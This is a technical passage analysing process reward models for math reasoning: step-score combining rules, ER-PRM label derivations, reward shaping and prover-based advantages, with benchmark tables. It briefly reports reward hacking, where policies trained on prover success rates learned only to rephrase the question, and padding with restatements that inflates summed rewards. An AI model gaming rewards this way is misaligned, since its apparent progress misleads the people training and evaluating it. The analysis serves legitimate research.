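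The Qwen team also found that hard labels worked better than soft ones after it filtered its data to keep only solutions where completions and a judge model agreed on the location of the error. Performance fell as the team raised the threshold for how many of the eight completions had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Completion-based labels are closest to correctness labels at the most lenient threshold.

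### Last, product and minimum compared

The team tested the three rules on the same scores, using each to choose among eight solutions for each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven problem sets. A majority vote solved 66.2%.

| Reward model | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
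| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Completions | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Completions | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Completions | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Completions | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Completions and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Completions and judge | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

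The paper concludes that the last-step rule does significantly better for models with completion-based labels, but its averages support this for only one of the four such models. They better support the other half of the claim, that the rule does less well for models whose labels came from people or were confirmed by a judge. The last-step rule came third for all three of those models.

Much of the last-step rule's deficit comes from one problem set, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On that set, the rule scored 1.3 to 5.5 points below the product for the four models with completion-based labels. On average across the other six sets, it scored highest for three of those four models. Its lead was about a point for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd (65.0, against 64.0 for the minimum), but less than a tenth of a point for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B.

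The exception may have a cause unrelated to the labels, though excluding a problem set because it doesn't fit a hypothesis is a poor way to defend the hypothesis. The model with human labels also lost 2.8 points on MMLU when it used the last step instead of the product. This is possibly because the last step of a multiple-choice solution picks a letter, while the GSM8K and MATH problems behind most of these reward models end in a number or an expression. If so, the last-step rule relies entirely on the step whose form is least familiar to the reward model. Policy training could cause the same problem if it changes how the policy states its final answers.

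The evidence for the last-step rule is no stronger with other policies and problems. With solutions from the 72-billion-parameter version of the policy, the product rule had the highest average for all four models trained on completion-based labels. With the smaller policy's solutions to three sets of Chinese school problems, the last-step rule had the lowest average for all four.

The Qwen team also checked which step each reward model scored lowest. The final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRM models, which derive step scores from outcome labels. This happened much less often with the team's own models. The team interprets the pattern as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome, and attributes it to developers tuning their models for best-of-N.

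A simpler explanation, at least for the model with completion-based labels, is that an accurate value model gives the final step of every wrong solution the lowest score, or a tie for the lowest, because the true success rate reaches 0 by the time the solution states its wrong answer. Even a majority vote missed about a third of these problems, so a large share of the solutions must have been wrong. When the final step has the lowest score, the minimum and the last-step rule return the same number, which helps explain why they differ so little in the table.

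### Earlier and later comparisons

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a stronger version of the pattern. They trained policies and reward models of 7 and 34 billion parameters on the easier problems in MATH and tested them on all difficulty levels. They compared seven combining rules: the minimum, the maximum, the product, the mean, the last step and two averages based on the odds that a step is correct. The last-step rule did not perform very well with the human labels of PRM800K but worked much better with Math-Shepherd's labels. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give the size of the gap.

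The same experiments included a third kind of reward model, which was trained on both PRM800K's step labels and outcome labels for whole solutions. The last-step rule worked much better for this mixed model too, although its step labels came from people. The best rule seems to depend on whether the model learned from its training data to predict the outcome at the last step.

Accuracy figures from Sun and colleagues support this reading. On test sets balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the model trained only on human step labels judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of final outcomes. An outcome reward model judged 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of outcomes correctly, and the mixed model 79.8% and 74.4%. A solution's last line can follow from the line above and still state a wrong answer. Since PRM800K's training labels stop at the first mistake, a model trained on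 them has little basis for scoring that line.

Sun and colleagues also found that the best rule depends on how the score is used. For both kinds of label, the minimum worked well in best-of-N and the product worked well in weighted voting, where each solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score.

Later work only partly supports choosing the rule by how the step labels were made. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, using the last step's reward did marginally better than the other rules with a Qwen reward model, although the Qwen team had found that it did worse with its own models. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, the mean did slightly better, which neither side of the argument would predict.

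Other experiments used a single rule without comparing it with alternatives. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of mathematics reward models on other subjects, every model used the minimum, including Math-Shepherd's, for which the Qwen team would recommend the last step. Math-Shepherd's model still improved on a plain majority vote by 3.3 percentage points in physics and 1.7 in mathematics. A 2026 comparison included SCAN, a method that corrects completion-based labels according to how confident the completing model is, and combined its step scores by multiplying them. SCAN averaged 54.2% on MATH problems, compared with 50.2% for a majority vote. Both models were therefore useful without the recommended rule, though the last step might have done better.

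### Learning step scores from final answers

That comparison comes from Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, who use a combining rule to train the reward model itself. Their method learns from final answers alone, but it aims to produce scores for correctness instead of future success. For each solution in the training data:

1. The reward model reads the solution and, after each step t, outputs p_t, the probability that the solution so far contains a mistake. A high number is bad here.
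2. The algorithm combines these into one prediction for the solution, p̂ = Σ_t w_t × p_t, with weights w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α). The steps that look worst get the largest weights. As the temperature α approaches 0, p̂ approaches the highest p_t, and as α grows, p̂ approaches the mean.
3. It compares p̂ with the label y, which is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, using the cross-entropy loss −y ln p̂ − (1 − y) ln(1 − p̂).
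4. It adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, treating the weights as constants.

If we write a step's score as r_t = 1 − p_t, then p̂ equals 1 minus PURE's soft-min weighting over steps. As with PURE, the loss can therefore push some steps' scores the wrong way. Treating the weights as constants in step 4 prevents this. In a test with α = 0.2, this change raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3.

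Jia and colleagues first tried a plain maximum, which fits the fact that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. The reward model soon turned into an outcome reward model, predicting almost no chance of a mistake until the final step, where its prediction jumped. This could happen because p_t refers to the whole solution up to step t. Once a solution contains a mistake, every later p_t should be high, so the last one alone is enough to predict the label. The maximum therefore did not train the model to find the mistake any earlier. The weighted sum avoids this by giving every step some weight.

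The paper proves that, for a small enough α, the true step labels are the only minimum of the expected loss. The proof assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. It also assumes a limit on how much more common any sequence of correct opening steps can be in wrong solutions than in right ones, because a sequence that almost always led to a wrong solution would look the same as a mistake.

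The main experiments used α = 1, which is far from taking a maximum. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong only at the last step, and the reward model correctly gives the nine sound steps 0 and the last step 1. At α = 1, p̂ is only 0.23, so the loss is large, and the model can reduce it by raising the scores of the sound steps. At α = 0.2, p̂ is 0.94, so raising those scores reduces the loss very little. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the risk. As they raised α, F1 scores fell on the easy problems of GSM8K and rose on the two hardest problem sets, where solutions contain more errors.

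The method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only the final answers in Math-Shepherd's data. Completion-based labels gave 27.8, and SCAN gave 29.1. PQM, which learns to rank steps, came closest at 38.1 and did better on the two hardest problem sets. The team chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, so that part is not an independent test. Without it, the lead over PQM shrinks from 2.1 points to about 1. All of these scores are well below the 56.5 that the Qwen team obtained from human labels with the same base model.

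The method averaged 55.2% over three policies when choosing among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to MATH problems, compared with 54.2% for SCAN and 53.8% for ordinary completion-based labels. Jia and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get all three of these results. PQM and two other rivals used the minimum step score instead, so differences between their results and the method's could come partly from the combining rule.

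In two further experiments, the team reduced step-labelled datasets to one label per solution (whether it contains any error) and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels. On PRM800K, the model did nearly as well as one trained on the full step labels. On the multi-subject data of Zeng and colleagues, it reached an F1 score of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for full step labels. The one-per-solution labels avoid a problem with final-answer labels, which mark a solution correct even if it reached the right answer through wrong steps. When the team replaced 20% of the correct PRM800K solutions with flawed ones labelled correct, F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

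The best α was 0.2 on PRM800K and 0.03 on the multi-subject data, compared with 1 in the main experiments. The method therefore needs some step labels to choose the temperature, though it needs none for training.

These results suggest that the source of the labels does not fully determine the rule, because the combining function used in training also affected what the scores meant. Final answers would seem to lead to scores that predict future success, and training on them with a maximum produced little more than an outcome reward model. Training on the same final answers with a weighted sum produced scores that locate errors better than completion-based labels do.

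### What the other scores add

If the last step's score is the best summary of a solution, it is unclear why anyone should train a process reward model, since an outcome reward model does the same job without step labels. Choosing among 8 solutions per problem with the last-step rule, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model picked a correct one for 68.5% of problems, compared with 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size. Multiplying the step scores instead raised the process model's result to 69.3%. With 64 solutions per problem, on a partly different group of problem sets, the outcome model reached 60.5% and the process model 59.2%.

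The objection is even stronger when a model trains on problems with known answers. Training can then use a verifiable reward, and a learned estimate of whether the answer is right can only add errors.

The usual reply is that the earlier scores have other uses, such as finding mistakes. The Qwen team had its outcome model score solutions step by step and got 38.9 on ProcessBench, about half the 78.3 of its process model. That is still better than the 26.6 to 31.5 of the four models in the table trained on completion-based labels, though these are roughly a tenth of the outcome model's size. Sun and colleagues found that their outcome model tended to predict whether the whole working was right, although it had learned only from final answers. An outcome model thus learns something about steps without step labels, and a process model has to improve on that.

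Step scores can also guide a search, in which the policy generates several possible next steps and the reward model's scores determine which to keep. A future-success score is the natural choice for scoring these unfinished solutions, because a correct step may still not lead to a correct answer. The Qwen team makes this point after trying a search with correctness scores. At every step, a 7-billion-parameter policy generated eight candidates, and the search kept the one that the 72-billion-parameter process model scored highest. This solved 66.6% of problems, compared with 66.5% when the outcome model was used to choose among eight complete solutions. The team suggests searches that can return to an earlier step after a bad choice, or scores that combine correctness with future success.

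In reinforcement learning, step scores can show which steps deserve credit. If the last score is the only reward, every step of a solution gets the same return, just as with an outcome reward. In the solution with success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the third step raised the chance of success by 0.3 and the second by only 0.1, but both would get the same return.

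## Choosing the rule by which policy wrote the completions

Labels made from completions go out of date as training improves the policy, and resampling them during training is expensive.

In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose ER-PRM, which uses the untrained policy's completions to label steps for the policy that training is heading towards. The method, first circulated in December 2024, changes how completions are combined into a step label, and the right formula depends on which policy wrote them.

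### Deriving the step label

Take a partial solution that the initial policy π0 can complete in many ways, each earning a reward of 1 or 0. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − (1/η) × KL(π, π0).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π0) over completions written by π. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is also called relative entropy, which is where the term "entropy-regularized" comes from.

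The best policy and its value follow in four steps:

1. Let Z be the mean of exp(η × reward) over completions from π0.
2. Define π* as π0 × exp(η × reward) / Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π* is a policy.
3. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives reward = (1/η) × [ln(π*/π0) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into (1/η) ln Z − (1/η) × KL(π, π*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*, where it equals (1/η) ln Z.

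ER-PRM uses (1/η) ln Z as the step label, where Z is the mean of exp(η × reward) over completions from π0. This label is the *soft-max over completions*, which is different from the softmax function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Yuan and colleagues arrive at the same average from a reward model trained only on outcomes.

The label is the highest value that any policy can reach from this step, where value is reward minus a penalty for moving away from π0. It is therefore not a success rate for either π0 or π*.

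The same label can also be computed from completions written by π*. Solving the definition of π* for π0 gives π0 = Z × π* × exp(−η × reward). The probabilities under π0 add up to 1, so Z times the mean of exp(−η × reward) over completions from π* equals 1. The label is therefore the *soft-min over completions*, which is −(1/η) times the natural log of that mean.

The soft-max gives extra weight to successes and the soft-min to failures because the two formulas start from different samples. π0 succeeds too rarely to represent the trained policy, so the soft-max compensates by counting its successes more heavily. Completions from π* already include the trained policy's additional successes.

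### A numerical check

If π0 succeeds from some step 25% of the time and η = 2, the mean of exp(2 × reward) is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7.389, or 2.597. The label is half the logarithm of that mean, or 0.477.

Successes make up 1.847 of the 2.597, so π* succeeds 71.1% of the time. The mean of exp(−2 × reward) over its completions is 0.289 × 1 + 0.711 × 0.135 = 0.385, and minus half the logarithm of that is again 0.477. The divergence of π* from π0 is 0.468, so the penalty is 0.234, and computing the objective directly also gives 0.711 − 0.234 = 0.477.

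Putting the wrong formula with a sample changes the label a lot:

| Completions from | Success rate | Soft-max | Soft-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 25.0% | 0.477 | 0.122 |
| π* | 71.1% | 0.856 | 0.477 |

The 0.856 would be the correct label if the penalty were measured from π* instead of π0. This matters if developers reset the reference policy to a recent version of the policy during training. That version then replaces π0, and the soft-max is the right formula for its completions. If the penalty is still measured from the original π0, a team that resamples completions from the trained policy and keeps the soft-max will overrate the step.

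The calculation can also be done one step at a time, because the soft-max label is the soft-max of the labels after each possible next step. Suppose π0 chooses equally between two next steps, one that leads to success 50% of the time and one that never does. Their labels at η = 2 are 0.717 and 0, and the soft-max of the two is 0.477, as before. π* chooses the better step 80.7% of the time and then succeeds 88.1% of the time, which gives 71.1% overall. Its improvement over π0 therefore comes partly from choosing better next steps and partly from succeeding more often after them.

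### When the formula has to change

The label depends on π0, η and the reward, none of which change during training. A team that samples completions once from π0 and takes the soft-max of their rewards therefore never needs to switch formulas. The labels still suit the original objective however far the policy moves, at least on the partial solutions in the dataset.

The combining rule has to change only if the policy in training writes the new completions. Zhang and colleagues infer that when a reward model and a policy train together, the rule should move gradually from soft-max to soft-min, because the policy starts at π0 and approaches π*. Their derivation covers only the two ends of this process and doesn't specify how the rule should change in between.

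The same algebra fills the gap if we assume a particular path. Suppose that at some point in training the policy is proportional to π0 × exp(β × reward), where β rises from 0 to η. An idealised algorithm would follow this path exactly if in each round it multiplied the probability of every completion by exp(a small number × reward) and rescaled. To recover an average under π0 from this policy's completions, weight each one by exp(−β × reward) and divide by the mean weight. The label becomes

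(1/η) × [ln of the mean of exp((η − β) × reward) − ln of the mean of exp(−β × reward)],

with both means taken over completions from the current policy. At β = 0 the second term vanishes and the soft-max is left. At β = η the first term vanishes, which leaves the soft-min.

With η = 2 and β = 1, a policy that started with a 25% success rate now succeeds 47.5% of the time. The mean of exp(reward) is 1.817 and the mean of exp(−reward) is 0.700. Their logarithms are 0.597 and −0.357. Half the difference between these is 0.477, the same label as before.

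"Gradually" could be read more simply as computing the soft-max and the soft-min on the current completions and blending them. At the halfway point in this example, an equal blend gives 0.481, which is close enough. At η = 10, a policy that started at 25% succeeds 98% of the time by β = 5. The soft-max and soft-min of its completions are 0.998 and 0.392, so an equal blend gives 0.695, which is too far from the correct label of 0.861.

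The exact formula needs a value for β, which no training program reports. With rewards of 0 and 1, β is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of success have grown. The odds in the first example went from 0.333 to 0.906, a factor of 2.718, so β = 1. But a real policy doesn't improve by the same factor everywhere. Suppose β = 1 is right on average, but the policy hasn't improved on one type of problem and still succeeds 25% of the time from a certain step. The formula then gives that step 0.265 instead of 0.477, because β = 1 implies that π0 succeeded less often there than it really did. Estimating β separately for each step would avoid this error, but it requires the success rate of π0 at that step, and the soft-max gives the label directly from that rate.

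Training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward. It may start to write longer solutions, or prefer one correct method to another. Each completion from such a policy needs an *importance weight*, its probability under π0 divided by its probability under the current policy π. The label is then (1/η) ln of the mean of (π0/π) × exp(η × reward).

This is correct for any policy that can still write everything π0 could, but the weights vary enormously because each is a product over all the tokens of a completion. If π0 gives every token in a 300-token completion 2% less probability than π does, the weight is 0.0023. If it gives every token 2% more, the weight is 380. The second completion would count more than 100,000 times as much as the first, so a single completion could carry nearly all the weight in a sample of 16.

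### What 16 completions can estimate

Even with the right formula, the label is an estimate from a few completions. The table shows the labels for different numbers of successes out of 16. The soft-max columns are for completions written by π0, and the soft-min column is for completions written by π*.

| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | Soft-max, η = 2 | Soft-max, η = 10 | Soft-min, η = 10 | Hard label |
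|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft-max always lies between the soft label and the hard label. It approaches the soft label as η shrinks and the hard label as η grows. At η = 10, one success in sixteen completions raises it from 0 to 0.72, so a single lucky guess is enough to make a bad step look good.

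The soft-min has the opposite weakness. At η = 10, a single failure moves it from 1 to 0.28. If the answer checker rejects one correct answer because of its formatting, a step whose completions were all correct gets the same label as a doubtful step.

Meanwhile, real failures become too rare to sample reliably. If π0 succeeds from a step 25% of the time, then at η = 10 π* fails about once in 7,300 completions. Sixteen completions will almost certainly all succeed, giving a label of 1 instead of the correct 0.861. A reliable soft-min estimate would take many thousands of completions per step, which rules out the soft-min at this η. At η = 2, π* still fails 28.9% of the time, so sixteen completions give a usable estimate.

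Hard problems cause the same trouble for the soft-max. Suppose π0 succeeds from a step once in 100 completions. The correct label at η = 10 is 0.54, but 85% of 16-completion samples contain no success and give a label of 0, and nearly all the rest contain one success and give 0.72. A reward model trained on many such steps would learn roughly their average label, 0.11. Averaging over more steps of the same kind doesn't help, because the logarithm makes the estimate too low on average, and only more completions per step would correct that.

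Here completions from a partly trained policy would be more useful than completions from the initial policy or the fully trained one. At β = 5, a policy that started at 1% succeeds 60% of the time, so a sample of 16 usually contains plenty of both successes and failures. About 88% of samples have between 7 and 12 successes, and for these the formula gives labels from 0.48 to 0.61, all fairly close to 0.54. The label is again sensitive to errors in β. If a team assumes β is 6 when it is 5, the label falls by about 0.1.

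### Choosing η

In the derivation, the training penalty determines η, so a team that knows its penalty can't choose η freely. At η = 25, the value in Math-Shepherd's training, one success in 16 gives a soft-max label of 0.89, and eight give 0.97. Every step with at least one success therefore gets a label between 0.89 and 1, which is hardly different from a hard label.

If developers drop the penalty altogether, η is infinite, and the soft-max gives 1 to any step from which π0 has some chance of success, however small. This value is correct for an ideal trained policy, which would always find the successful completion, but it doesn't distinguish between such steps. Real training never reaches this ideal, because it stops after a limited number of updates and a policy can't learn from successes it never samples.

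A smaller η keeps more of the differences between steps. Zhang and colleagues tried several values, treating η as a setting to tune rather than a quantity fixed by the penalty. This is reasonable, but a label with a tuned η is no longer the value of the objective that the policy is trained on. It is one of a family of averages between the soft label and the hard label, and its merit depends on how well it works.

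### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem and 16 completions from each step, or 2,400 completions for a problem whose solutions average ten steps. They compared a reward model trained on soft-max labels with models trained on soft and hard labels, using each to choose among 64 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with two policies from 2024 or earlier.

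| Policy | Soft labels | Hard labels | Soft-max labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 39.7 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek | 50.9 | 53.1 | 53.5 |

The soft-max labels scored highest for both policies. They beat hard labels by 1.2 points (about six problems) for Mistral and 0.4 points (about two problems) for DeepSeek. An accuracy near 40% or 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Comparing labels on the same problems is usually somewhat more precise, but a two-problem lead is no evidence of a difference. For DeepSeek, soft-max labels beat soft labels by a more substantial 2.6 points, but hard labels also beat soft labels by 2.2 points.

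Best-of-N is a weak test of this theory. A higher success rate under π0 always means a higher soft-max label, so with perfectly accurate scores, soft and soft-max labels would rank steps the same way. The differences in the table must come from how the reward models learned from noisy labels.

These experiments scored each solution by its minimum step score, as in Math-Shepherd. The derivation doesn't lead to that choice, and the case for using only the last score applies to soft-max labels too. But soft-max labels make the minimum less harmful, because they account for a better policy and so penalise a solution less for the failures of other completions from its early steps. For the correct solution with success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the soft-max raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.72 at η = 2 and to 0.93 at η = 10, and the product from 0.27 to 0.54 at η = 2.

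Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model in training, with one round of *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, then trains on the ones the reward model scores highest, as ordinary examples. They report gains there too. This shows that the reward model can select useful training examples, but the setup doesn't involve the switch from soft-max to soft-min, because the reward model scores solutions from the starting policy and training ends before anyone samples new completions to relabel the steps. Plain fine-tuning on selected solutions also has no penalty coefficient that would fix η.

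The paper therefore tests only the soft-max on completions from a fixed policy, not the soft-min or a rule that changes gradually as the policy improves. The part of the theory specific to changing policies rests on a mathematical argument that holds exactly only if the policy follows the assumed path.

### A comparison by another group

Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared their method with ER-PRM and other baselines in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B as base models. They fine-tuned each one on mathematics to serve as the policy, and also used each as the starting point for the reward models. They chose among 128, 256 or 512 solutions per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

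ER-PRM did slightly worse overall than Math-Shepherd's labels, with averages of 58.8% against 59.0% for the smaller Qwen model, 66.2% against 66.3% for the larger one and 50.6% against 51.3% for Llama. It also did no better than an outcome reward model with the smaller Qwen model (58.9%), though it was 1.5 points ahead with the larger one. The averages hide a difference between problem sets. On the easy problems of GSM8K, ER-PRM beat Math-Shepherd's labels in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 0.8 points. On MATH-500 it lost all nine, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew:

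| Base model | Math-Shepherd, best of 128 | Math-Shepherd, best of 512 | ER-PRM, best of 128 | ER-PRM, best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 42.7 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 40.2 |

A larger pool of solutions is more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Chen and colleagues attribute the stalled or falling accuracy of several of their baselines to this general kind of misranking. The soft-max might make this misranking worse on hard problems, where a single lucky completion can raise the label of a bad step, but no experiment in the paper isolates that cause. The comparison does show that the small advantage on MATH500 in the original paper didn't carry over to other models and larger pools.

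The same paper also compares soft and hard labels, the two averages that the soft-max lies between. Its method, BiRM, gives each step a correctness score, learned from DeepSeek-V3's judgements, and a future-success score, learned from completions, then adds the two with a weight on the second. Chen and colleagues trained the future-success part on each kind of label, with eight completions per step. Soft labels were better by 0.2 to 0.7 points in every comparison across two base models, two problem sets and two pool sizes. Zhang and colleagues had found hard labels better with both of their policies, and the Qwen team had preferred hard labels after filtering its data.

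The results are close and inconsistent, so the choice of average over completions seems to matter less than what the labels measure. Adding the correctness score made a larger difference, with BiRM averaging 61.0%, 68.3% and 54.1% for the three base models, 2.0 to 2.8 points above Math-Shepherd's labels. All of these experiments keep the policy fixed while the reward model chooses among its solutions, so they don't test the proposed move from soft-max to soft-min.

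## Rewarding the change each step makes

A step score can also measure how much the step changed the success rate. In the same correct solution as before, the success rates after the four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The policy's success rate before it writes anything is 0.4, so the steps raised it by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. If each step's reward is the increase it produced, the rewards add up to 0.6, the final success rate minus the initial one.

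Suppose the solution also restates the question after its third step. The success rate stays at 0.9, so the restatement earns no reward. If each step's reward were its success rate instead, the original solution would earn a total of 3.0. One restatement would raise the total to 3.9, and ten would raise it to 12.0.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the change in success rate the *advantage* of a step. A step that lowers the success rate has a negative advantage, so a policy can't increase its total by making a mistake and then repairing it.

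How training credits the changes matters as much as the changes themselves. Standard training code gives each step the sum of the rewards from that step on:

| Step | Success rate after it | Return, summing rates | Return, summing changes | Its own change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

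When the code sums the changes, each step's return equals the final outcome, 1, minus the success rate before that step. This is an outcome reward with a baseline subtracted, and the third step gets less than the first although it helped more. The third step gets the most credit only in the last column.

### Bonuses that leave the preferred policy unchanged

In *potential-based reward shaping*, a designer assigns a number, the potential, to every position a policy can reach. Moving from one position to the next earns a bonus equal to the new potential minus the old one. (With discounting, the new potential is first multiplied by the discount factor.) Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding these bonuses to the original reward doesn't change which policies are best.

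When the bonuses are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the last potential minus the first. If every finished solution has a potential of 0, the bonuses for any solution to a given problem add up to the same number, so they can't change the ranking, even if the intermediate potentials are badly wrong.

If the potentials are success rates, a finished solution has a potential of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Adding the bonuses with weight α then gives a total of (1 + α) × outcome, minus a constant that depends only on the problem. This doesn't change the ranking of solutions, but if training also penalises departure from the initial policy, the larger reward acts like a larger η. With η = 10 and α = 1, the regularised optimum is the same as with η = 20 and no bonuses.

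The cancellation fails if each bonus counts only towards the step that earned it. Suppose the bonuses come from a second model, whose success rate is 0.5 at some point in a solution. The policy can write step X, after which the second model succeeds 80% of the time but the policy only 50%. Or it can write step Y, after which the second model still succeeds 50% of the time and the policy 60%. With α = 1, the average returns are:

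| Next step | Outcome only | Outcome plus summed bonuses | Outcome plus its own bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the bonuses are summed, the policy's later failures after X cancel the early gain, so Y still ranks above X. X ranks higher if each step gets only its own bonus. This is useful when X is the better approach and the policy hasn't yet learned to finish it, but it is a risk if the second model is a poor guide.

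### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use bonuses of this second kind on purpose. They measure each change in success rate under a separate *prover policy*, written μ, and train the policy π by adjusting the log-probability of each step in proportion to

Q_π + α × A_μ.

Q_π is the policy's own success rate after the step, and A_μ is the prover's success rate after the step minus its success rate before. The formula comes from an objective that adds up these changes in the prover's success rate over the positions that the previous version of the policy visited. Because the objective treats those positions as fixed, a step gets no credit for progress that later steps make.

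The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, the formula becomes (1 + α) × Q_π minus α times the success rate before the step. The subtracted term is the same for every possible next step, so on average it has no effect on training. That leaves the outcome reward multiplied by a constant.

Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a useful prover. The change in the prover's success rate, A_μ, must vary enough between the steps the policy might write, and it must not conflict too strongly with the change in the policy's own success rate, A_π. Assuming exact success rates, they prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement from one small update. The bound rises with the variance of A_μ and falls as A_μ and A_π become opposed.

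Very weak and very strong provers both fail the first condition because their A_μ is close to 0. A very weak prover almost never succeeds, whatever the step, while a very strong one almost always succeeds, even after a useless or mistaken step. A weaker model can therefore be a better prover than a stronger one, and a prover can help a policy that already outperforms it.

One convenient family of provers samples K completions from the policy and keeps a correct one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this *best-of-K prover* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much it registers when a step improves the policy's own success rate:

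| Policy's success rate before and after | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

A large K helps where the policy nearly always fails but is useless where the policy succeeds half the time. A prover built from the current policy would therefore need a smaller K as training progresses. Setlur and colleagues do not settle how to choose good provers for a changing policy, but they suggest training the prover and policy together.

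A reward model trained on hard labels with K completions estimates the probability that at least one of K completions from a step reaches the correct answer, which is the success rate of a best-of-K prover. Math-Shepherd uses K = 8, so the difference between two consecutive scores from its model estimates progress under a best-of-8 prover.

The theory supports the choice of prover more than it supports rewarding changes in success rate instead of success rates themselves. At a given position, the two rewards differ by a constant, so they rank the possible next steps identically. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that swapping them has no effect in their idealised update, which considers every possible next step. The difference matters when an algorithm compares steps from different positions or learns from only a few samples. In their experiments, policies trained on the success rates of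 strong provers learned only to rephrase the question.

Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of prover strength on a small artificial task. The policy had to produce a sequence of ten tokens containing a hidden run of five, and was rewarded only for the complete run. They set the prover's strength on a numerical scale where the initial policy was at 5. With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, about ten times as fast as with the outcome reward alone. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. The experiment used nearly exact success rates, so it doesn't test whether a learned model can supply them.

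### Search and training with a prover

For the mathematics tests, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. They also trained 9-billion-parameter models to predict success rates, and used these predictions to compute how each step changed the prover's success rate. They call the resulting reward models *process advantage verifiers*.

The first application was beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps several partial solutions at a time. If the search ranks next steps by success rate alone, it can keep a step that lowers the success rate of a promising solution by 0.05 and drop one that raises the success rate of a weaker solution by 0.20. Adding the change in the prover's success rate to the ranking makes the search more likely to keep the second step.

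With a best-of-4 prover, beam search was 8 to 10% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. It also used less computation, but how much less is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 1.5 to 5 times and its results section gives 5 to 10 times. For the smallest policy, best-of-4 provers did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 provers. When the three Gemma models served as provers for each other, the 9-billion-parameter model was the best prover for the 27-billion-parameter policy, better than the policy itself.

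Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller policies, comparing the combined reward with the outcome reward alone. The combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter policy and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter one, in both cases over 7% more than the outcome reward did. It also reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The trained 2-billion-parameter policy was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in N attempts, for every N up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because useful steps are rewarded even in solutions that end in a wrong answer.

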